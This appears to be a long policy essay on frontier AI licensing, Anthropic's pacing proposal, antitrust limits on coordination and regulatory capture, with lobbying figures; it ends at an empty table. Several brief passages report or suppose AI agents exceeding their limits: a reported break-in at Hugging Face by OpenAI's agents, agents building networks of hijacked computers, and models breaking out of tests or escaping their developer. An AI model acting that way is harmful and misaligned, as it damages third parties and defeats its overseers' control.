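An exemption for small firms does much less for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI or Google, because that company will need a licence as soon as it succeeds. It will then have to pass tests that its competitors may have helped to write. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains about Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams still let those companies write the rules and shut others out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives a historical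 parallel. During the Depression, the president of General Electric, Gerard Swope, promoted a plan for trade associations that would keep prices high, and it applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. An exemption for small firms is therefore weak evidence that a plan won't harm competition.

The exemption also weakens security. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and if the threshold is based on revenue, nobody has to test it. A threshold based on computing power would leave fewer dangerous models untested, but it would also give less relief to a well-funded start-up, whose first frontier model would exceed it.

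### What a cartel needs

Licence holders can be protected from newcomers and still compete hard with one another. To become a cartel, they would also have to limit that competition, which is difficult because each member gains by cheating, as with voluntary safety promises. A lasting cartel therefore needs an agreed limit on what its members produce or charge, and ways to detect and punish cheating. It also has to keep out newcomers, who never agreed to the limit.

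| What a cartel needs | Licence terms that could supply it | Pacing terms that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on output | Caps on training runs; fixed release dates | Joint limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research |
| Detection of cheating | Reports on chip use | Published progress figures; evaluators inside each company |
| Punishment | Fines, revocation, loss of access to chips | Very little, unless a government adds it |
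| Barriers to newcomers | Expensive or slow approval | Few, unless the limits also bind outsiders |

A licence is the more powerful of the two instruments, mainly because it lets the state punish companies. Members of an ordinary cartel can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so cartels often collapse. If the state revoked the licence of any company that exceeded the agreed limit, it would be enforcing the agreement for the cartel.

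The American Conservative argues that transparency carries the same danger. It says American railways once lobbied for a rule requiring every railway to publish its rates. After the rates became public, no railway could secretly undercut the others, and customers lost their discounts. The magazine compares this to Amodei's wish for outsiders to verify what every developer is doing.

The comparison holds for detection, but it matters who receives the information. A safety regulator needs to know how fast each company is progressing, while the companies need to know this about one another only if they intend to match their speeds. A law could send the figures to the regulator alone, and a developer that objected would have to explain why its competitors should see them. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, by late November OpenAI had instead published figures showing how much better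 its models had become at predicting text during training, and it proposed that other companies do the same and that the figures serve as a measure for pacing. Publishing them lets both the public and competitors check a promise to slow down.

The companies would have a financial motive. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. The American Conservative argues that the companies could all spend less if none of them had to fear being overtaken.

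A speed limit at the frontier, by contrast, holds back the leader first. Anthropic's version applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that wording, a company six months behind could work at full speed until it caught up, which is an odd rule for a cartel of leaders to choose. The rule would still protect the leaders from being overtaken, so the suspicion that it serves them remains. But critics shouldn't treat licensing and pacing as one scheme, because an expensive licence mostly hurts companies trying to enter the market, while a speed limit mostly hurts the company in front.

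### Amodei's three steps

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

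His first step was the permanent access for outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. It needs no agreement between competitors.

The second step was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two forms this could take. One would require a developer to pass specified safety checks before going further if its model can break into computers on its own at a certain success rate. The other would limit inputs to AI development, such as the computing power in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI.

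In the third step, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei imagined four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei (2026) does not want a full pause now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay, published in November, puts more weight on legislation than the first part did, and its most novel proposal is a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already bars the use of a new frontier model in research on future models for 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an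 agency could extend, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

Musk endorsed pacing in September but seemed to mean something weaker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported him saying that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

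### What antitrust law allows

The second step may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by weighing benefits against harms. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and a safety justification would then probably not make it legal.

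They cite a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The case is awkward for Amodei because the engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and they lost.

The antitrust risk of sharing information between developers depends mainly on what they share. Suppose Anthropic notices criminals using a particular trick to make its model write malicious code, and describes the trick to Google. Google can then block it, and both companies still decide for themselves what to release and when. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output,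 customers or strategic plans.

If Anthropic and Google instead agreed that neither would release a new model before June, they would be limiting output, and the 2014 statement would not help them. A checkpoint, where companies promise not to release models that fail a certain test, falls in between. It delays only the models that fail, so it resembles a safety standard. But if the companies set the test so that every new model fails for six months, they have in effect agreed not to release new models during that time.

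Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for a waiver for talks on joint limits to the pace of development.

Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, and said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". An exemption would let today's developers cooperate instead of competing, and regulation might keep out newcomers who could otherwise undercut them. Together, the two could give developers most of what they need to form a cartel. Some smaller technology companies share his concern, according to PYMNTS.

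The Justice Department has been more welcoming, although it doesn't favour an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is reportedly considering new guidance. It can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would sue. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before him, says antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety and security.

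Unlike an exemption, guidance does not stop state governments and private plaintiffs from suing, because it only describes how federal officials intend to use their discretion. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to stay out of even a harmless arrangement.

OpenAI says it needs no waiver. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, likened OpenAI's joint safety work with Anthropic and Google to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit. This position is reasonable for shared tests and threat information, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's support for pacing, unless he expects each company to slow down separately or the government to set the pace.

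Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As described, the bill would not permit an agreement on pace or release dates, so it would give Amodei only part of what he asked for. It would also do little to protect these companies from competition, unless they refused to share warnings with smaller developers.

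Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the start of December, when the public argument was mostly about chip exports to China, and it is uncertain whether the final text will include the exemption.

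### What one company can achieve by slowing down alone

Critics of a waiver often say that any company worried about its models can slow down by itself. The best reply is that the company would fall behind its competitors and the danger would barely be delayed.

Suppose company A would reach some dangerous capability on 1 March and company B would reach it on 1 May. If A waits six months, B gets there first, on 1 May. A has lost its lead, and the world has gained two months. In general, the world gains the length of the delay or the lead, whichever is shorter. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so no single company can delay a capability for long by waiting alone. If A and B both wait six months, the capability arrives on 1 September and the world gains the full six months.

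The same arithmetic limits what American companies can do together. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most in the usual case, yet he hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two". American companies could not gain that much time if Chinese developers kept up their present speed. This explains why he combines pacing with controls on chip exports and an attempt at agreement with China. (Chinese developers might slow down somewhat anyway, since they learn from American models.)

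Anthropic's decision to slow down is a small test of what a company gives up by doing so before its competitors. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The reply is weaker when the danger comes from a company's own agents. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its next model less likely to break out of a test, that model becomes safer whatever Google does. The same goes for protecting its weights from thieves. A company that slows down alone does least to prevent misuse, because a criminal can switch to whichever competitor's model is most capable and least guarded.

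Even people who accept the argument about racing may not want the companies involved to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", but points out that Anthropic is currently winning and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's position is closer to Karpf's than the argument over the waiver suggests. He wrote in September that the most effective way to pace development is regulation that covers every American frontier developer, and he defended voluntary coordination mainly because laws take time. If Congress imposed a 90-day waiting period on every developer, the companies would not need to agree on one themselves, and the Sherman Act would not be an obstacle.

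Someone would still have to detect violations. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so enforcing a speed limit would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building. Congress could require that of American companies, but an agreement with China would need the same access to Chinese data centres.

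## How regulated firms come to control their regulators

Licensing and pacing rules both need officials to enforce them, and developers have good reason to influence what those officials check. The best-known account of how companies gain such influence is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the American economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. People have associated the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler ever since, although he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

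### What an industry wants from the state

Unlike even the richest company, the state can coerce people. Stigler lists four ways an industry can profit from this power: by asking for a subsidy, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to suppress margarine.

Stigler thought most industries would rather have control over entry than cash, because new companies would claim a share of any subsidy. American oil refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners as the quotas, but they would have had to share it with every newcomer. In trucking, would-be carriers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, yet the number of licensed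 carriers kept falling while the amount of freight grew.

A licence for frontier AI models would control who can enter the market, and a ban on open-weight models would remove a substitute for hosted ones. Other industries could also use such powers against AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, media companies and others whose business AI threatens could lobby a central AI regulator. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work.

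American railways did something similar to their competitors in trucking, and Stigler examined this case most closely. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared weight limits across the states. Heavier trucks were legal where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

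The influence of the farmers and the railways supports Stigler's theory. But heavy trucks damage bad roads, so the link with road quality suggests that the states were at least partly protecting the public. A ProMarket critique published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the line about the industry's benefit as the main example.

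Stigler's evidence also shows that regulation doesn't always favor the largest companies. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. However, this pattern is typical of industries with many firms, and frontier AI has few.

### Who has a reason to fight

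Stigler thought informed voters would defeat a rule that costs the public more than it gives the industry if they could vote on it directly. But people can't vote on every quota and licence, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and somebody then has to persuade them.

According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took his account of who does the persuading from another economist, Mancur Olson. Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose, for example, that a rule lets four AI companies charge 200 million users $5 more each. Each company gains $250 million, and the users together lose $1 billion. But a user who fights the rule can save at most $5, which is barely worth the time it takes to read the rule.

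Suppose that a $20 million lobbying campaign would make the rule 10 percentage points more likely to pass. The campaign is worth $25 million on average to each company, so any one of them would pay for it alone. If 100 companies shared the same $1 billion, the campaign would be worth only $1 million to each, and they would first have to agree on how to split the cost.

An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $100 million to the users, or 50 cents each, and would cost them 10 cents each. But no single user's 10 cents would decide whether the campaign went ahead, so each does better by keeping the money and hoping others pay.

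The same imbalance can also work against a good rule. Suppose a testing requirement would cost each of the four companies $250 million and save each of 200 million people $10 in losses from fraud and break-ins. The public would save $2 billion and the companies would spend $1 billion, yet each company would again have far more reason to lobby than any individual. We therefore can't infer from Olson's logic whether companies will want more regulation or less, only that they will probably fight harder than the public for whichever they want.

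The example leaves out other organized groups. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI has much more than $5 at stake. Meta and Nvidia also had plenty of money and access when they opposed the White House's draft order on an industry regulator, and the draft stalled. The four companies would face equally well-organized opponents on questions that divide the industry, so the public is most exposed when the whole industry wants the same thing.

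### Five channels of influence

Firms can capture a regulator without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture often works through gaps in expertise, job moves between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda.

Campaign money and lobbying usually work together. A company gives money to legislators on the committee that oversees its industry. The donation helps the company's lobbyist get a meeting, though it may not buy a vote. The lobbyist brings arguments and a draft amendment, and a legislator with a small staff may find it easier to edit that draft than to write another. Companies that have not yet been founded can't lobby at all. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, points out that established companies have an advantage because they have already paid to set up their lobbying operations.

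The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between an industry and its regulator. An AI regulator would need people who understand how developers train and test models, and most of those people work for developers. *Both eyes open* (2023) notes that people qualified to work in the industry often have the skills and contacts to work at the regulator too. Officials who came from a developer may trust former colleagues too readily, and those who hope to join one later may avoid making enemies there. But officials with industry experience also know where problems are likely to be, and some officials may try to impress future employers by being tough. A ban on hiring from developers could leave the regulator with nobody who understands the tests.

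Regulators would still depend on the industry for information even if nobody changed jobs. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators may lack technical expertise, and that even experts on the staff may not know how companies use the technology in practice. Officials therefore ask the companies, which tend to recommend their own internal procedures as "best practice". The officials write those procedures into a rule, and a competitor that works differently has to change its methods or leave the market. Hassabis's proposal would make this dependence explicit at first, since developers would help design the tests for their own models.

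Dickinson, who opposes most laws written for a single technology, gives the example of California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had threatened to put a privacy measure directly to voters. To prevent that, legislators hurriedly passed their own law, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The rush made legislators more dependent on anyone who already had a draft, and the same could happen after a serious AI attack.

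Shared outlook and status influence officials more slowly. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call this cultural capture. Officials may have gone to the same universities as developers, have friends in common with them, and admire their work. These officials come to see the industry's view as common sense. For example, an official might spend years on the risk that a future model escapes from its developer and hardly think about the fraud that criminals commit with existing models. There may be no misconduct to find, because the official is sincere and has received nothing from the industry.

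In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because he expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. The letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen, not that it did.

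The last channel is an alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists made the law respectable, so politicians could support it without appearing to help the bootleggers.

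The R Street Institute applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI. It casts safety advocates, many of whom it accepts are sincere, as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. In its account, the advocates convince the public that AI is dangerous, and legislators want to act. The developers then help write rules that cost smaller competitors more, and anyone who objects to the details seems to be objecting to safety.

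Unlike bootleggers, who made money by breaking the Sunday ban, a developer that supports licensing would have to obey the licence itself. The ban moved some drinkers to another seller without stopping them, but a licence that requires the developer to protect its weights will make them harder to steal, even if the developer mainly hoped to burden a competitor.

### Rules that exclude and rules that do too little

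Influence through any of these channels can make rules stricter or weaker. Wei and colleagues note that most people who discuss capture in AI mean Stigler's version, in which established companies want strict rules to keep out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss's book also examines corrosive capture, which weakens rules, and Carpenter uses American drug regulation as his example. The laws a company supports and opposes should depend on which kind of capture it seeks.

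| | Capture that excludes competitors | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that leading firms support | Licences; expensive tests that every entrant must pass | Voluntary promises; weak national laws that override stricter local ones |
| Laws that they oppose | Exemptions for small firms and open-weight models | Large fines; liability for damage; short deadlines for reporting incidents |
| Enforcement that they want | Strict, especially for newcomers | Few inspectors and little money |
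| Who loses most | Competitors, and users who pay higher prices | People whom the rule should have protected |

A company can try to keep out competitors and reduce its own costs at the same time. For example, it might support an expensive licence while asking Congress to limit its liability for accidents. We can therefore learn very little from a company's support for "regulation" in general. In 2023 Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to step in. This is some evidence against the theory that safety rules only serve incumbents, although a challenger that expects to become a leader soon may want rules that keep out later competitors.

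The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried about rules that were too weak or missing altogether. For security, this is usually worse than rules that limit competition.

Weak rules can even be worse than none. *Both eyes open* warns that a captured regulator may make decision-makers less likely to act on a danger, because they think somebody is already handling it. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of two companies, one that builds a general AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second company can lead to less investment in safety than having no rules. For example, the first company might leave the safety work to the second, which then does only the little that the law requires. The result is theoretical, but it gives legislators a reason to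 look closely when developers of general AI systems suggest regulating their customers instead.

### What would prove capture

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, complains that people use the term "capture" too loosely. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it is contrary to the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. By this test, it isn't capture when legislators mistakenly write a bad rule without industry influence, or when a company lobbies for a rule that serves the public.

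Suppose a regulator proposes that developers report break-ins by their agents within three days. The companies object, and the final rule allows 15 days. Someone who alleges capture should first show that the objections caused the change. Successive drafts and meeting records might provide evidence of this, or evidence that officials had already decided on 15 days. The critic should then show that the public is worse off, perhaps because other organizations with the same vulnerability would have to wait up to 12 more days for a warning. But if reports filed within three days were usually wrong and misdirected investigators, the longer deadline might be better for everyone, in which case it would not be capture even though the companies benefited.

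Many accusations of regulatory capture show only that firms benefit from a regulation. Stigler encouraged this by arguing that researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. In a later example, large textile companies stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories once they had paid to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss argue that rules often last because American law is hard to change or because the public likes them, and that Viscusi needed more evidence to choose between these explanations.

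The public interest is also hard to define. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and fairness, but preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. This makes security one of the easier areas in which to apply the test, since people who disagree about other goals can agree that a rule should reduce break-ins without unreasonable drawbacks. They will still disagree about which drawbacks are reasonable, especially when one of them is less competition.

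Companies make accusations of capture too, sometimes to defeat rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations and warn against declaring AI policy captured while the debate continues. Carpenter and Moss compare critics who allege capture too hastily to an investigator who would convict a son of murder because he had argued with his father. Accusing a particular agency should require stronger evidence than that, but someone designing a new agency needn't wait for proof of capture before guarding against it.

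### Is AI safety unusually exposed?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. As Dickinson summarizes the argument, industries are especially prone to capture when they innovate quickly, know much more than their regulators and have concentrated resources. AI has all three features, so Metcalf expects AI safety rules to be at high risk. Captured rules would shut out smaller developers, harm the public and unjustly enrich the largest companies.

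Rapid innovation makes officials more dependent on the industry, because what they learned last year may no longer be true. But it also makes a barrier to competitors harder to maintain. If a company gets a rule written around today's training methods, a competitor may discover a cheaper method that the rule doesn't cover. The company would then have to lobby for a new rule, so fast progress probably favours companies that can afford to lobby continually over those that win once.

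The strongest part of the case is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by Congress's audit office that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. Still, a regulator can learn a lot by asking companies that disagree with one another. If one developer claims that a test is impossible and its competitor already runs it, officials don't need to be experts to notice the contradiction. This works less well when every developer gives the same convenient answer.

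The evidence on concentration is mixed. The R Street Institute cites research showing that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and says that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. It argues that this competition gives the leaders a reason to seek protection. Metcalf, by contrast, sees the danger in concentrated resources. Both can be right, since a few rich companies may have the means to lobby and also fear losing their lead. But if critics count both concentration and competition as signs of capture, neither helps much in telling whether capture has happened.

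Even if all three premises hold, they don't show that AI is unusually exposed to regulatory capture, because finance and medicine also have rich companies that know more than their regulators. AI does seem to change faster and to have fewer experts in government, which is a good reason for caution, but these are differences of degree.

Metcalf's definition of capture includes injustice, so the claim that captured rules are unjust is partly true by definition. Anyone who makes this claim about a particular safety rule still has to show that the rule enriches someone unjustly. A small developer has a fair complaint if a licence stops it from releasing a model because the safety paperwork costs too much, but a much weaker one if the model failed a sound test that larger developers also have to pass.

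### Why a company's motive does not settle the question

Whether a rule reduces crime depends on what it makes people do and how criminals respond, not on its sponsor's motive. A lock manufacturer that lobbies for a law requiring locks on every door may care only about sales, but the locks would still stop some burglars. A ban on black clothing at night could stop none, even if the campaigner who persuaded the city to adopt it was sincere.

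Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, argues that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The United States requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the expense far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost also drove many smaller banks out of business. In both cases, we can't infer from large companies' gains whether patients or depositors were better protected.

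A company's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word for something. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to suspect self-interest more when an actor seems to care less about ethics. This is sensible advice if a developer says its model is too dangerous for anyone else to inspect. It helps much less in deciding whether 15 days is too long to wait for an incident report, because outsiders can examine that question themselves.

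A company's motive can also suggest which parts of its proposal to check. Suppose a developer asks Congress to require the method it already uses to protect model weights. Congress should ask security experts whether a cheaper method would stop the same thieves. If so, the law could require that level of protection and let each company choose how to achieve it. If not, Congress should require the developer's method, even though competitors will have to pay to catch up.

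## Evidence of capture in AI policy

Researchers have found plenty of industry influence on AI policy. They have found it harder to link that influence to a particular decision that harmed the public, partly because the United States still has few AI rules to examine.

### Three ways of looking for influence

The simplest way to look for capture is to ask people who watch the policy process. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with government staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organizations, and none were with people then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

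In 15 of the interviews, experts brought up agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One expert complained that developers draw attention to the text and images their models produce, while police and military uses get less scrutiny. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where Congress is at a disadvantage. Experts brought up advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, in 13 interviews and industry influence on academic research in 10. In 9, they brought up the control of information, such as OpenAI telling the public less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

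These figures are the number of interviews in which each method came up, so they are weak evidence of how well a method works. The interviewers also showed experts a table of possible methods before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers.

Most of the experts did not think US AI policy had already been captured. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date now. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI at the time, so the experts' main fear, that rules would be weak or absent, was largely a forecast.

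*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in the news instead. The researchers listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two people read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism they found. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The readers recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

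This number depends heavily on judgment. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. They then settled their differences through discussion and dropped cases on which they couldn't agree. This is a legitimate way to code difficult material, but another pair of readers could easily have reached a different total.

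The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected and 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The researchers had chosen the first group because those articles were about capture, so they would be expected to find more of it there. The Reuters figures may also be too low, since short reports on summits seldom mention who met whom beforehand.

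Suppose Reuters reports that an executive told a summit that a proposed rule would stifle innovation. A reader can classify this as an attempt to influence policy, but the article probably won't show whether any official changed the rule, or whether the executive was right. Some of the 27 mechanisms would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition even if they succeeded. For example, a company that breaks copyright law doesn't necessarily influence the people who write the rules.

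Birhane and colleagues accept most of this, and write that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and they write on their project page that the work "pinpoints the growing threat" they see in AI companies' influence. The count can't show that the threat is growing. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two to about three by the French summit in early 2025, but this could reflect what Reuters chose to cover.

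The study is more useful as evidence of what the companies were asking for. The most common arguments the readers recorded were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it creates red tape (15%). Companies seeking strict rules to burden their competitors would not normally make these arguments.

A third study examined what companies tell American regulators in writing. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. Some scholars worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments about AI, submitted in response to 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies.

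Companies cited less evidence than most other organizations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies. The AI model that extracted the citations missed roughly 10% to 20% of them in a test, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

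Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may have influence in other ways. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to the associations that represent them. A company can also make its best case in a private meeting, or rely on its reputation instead of citing sources. The paper's discussion section wrongly states that business commenters refer to their own research most often. In the paper's data, 16% of the research works businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities.

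The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies apparently often discuss a comment to protect themselves in court and then do what they had already planned.

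### Money in Washington

Lobbying is easier to measure, because American law requires companies to report what they spend on it. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company. They add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying law's definition.

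Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and passed that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts the half-year totals at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Including the third quarter, Anthropic, the company most associated with asking for regulation, spent $5.64 million in nine months, while OpenAI spent $3.75 million.

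The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together a year later, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and content moderation. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

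Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports a larger figure, almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. This total includes lobbying for groups other than AI developers. In 2023 the groups lobbying on AI already included the recording industry, which wanted to restrict the use of creative works, and AARP, which represents older Americans and was worried about age discrimination in hiring. Still, public-interest groups are heavily outnumbered. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

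Election spending is larger than the developers' lobbying budgets and comes from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to what it sees as excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That donation was about three and a half times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

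Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic's donation shows that he exaggerated, but opponents of regulation do have more money.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show whether it got the policy it wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. For example, OpenAI's recent filing lists antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors. OpenAI has said publicly that it needs no antitrust waiver, but the filing doesn't show whether it told officials the same thing.

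Public positions on particular bills are more informative. The table covers five proposals on which several companies took sides.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition or requests for weaker terms |
|---|---|---|
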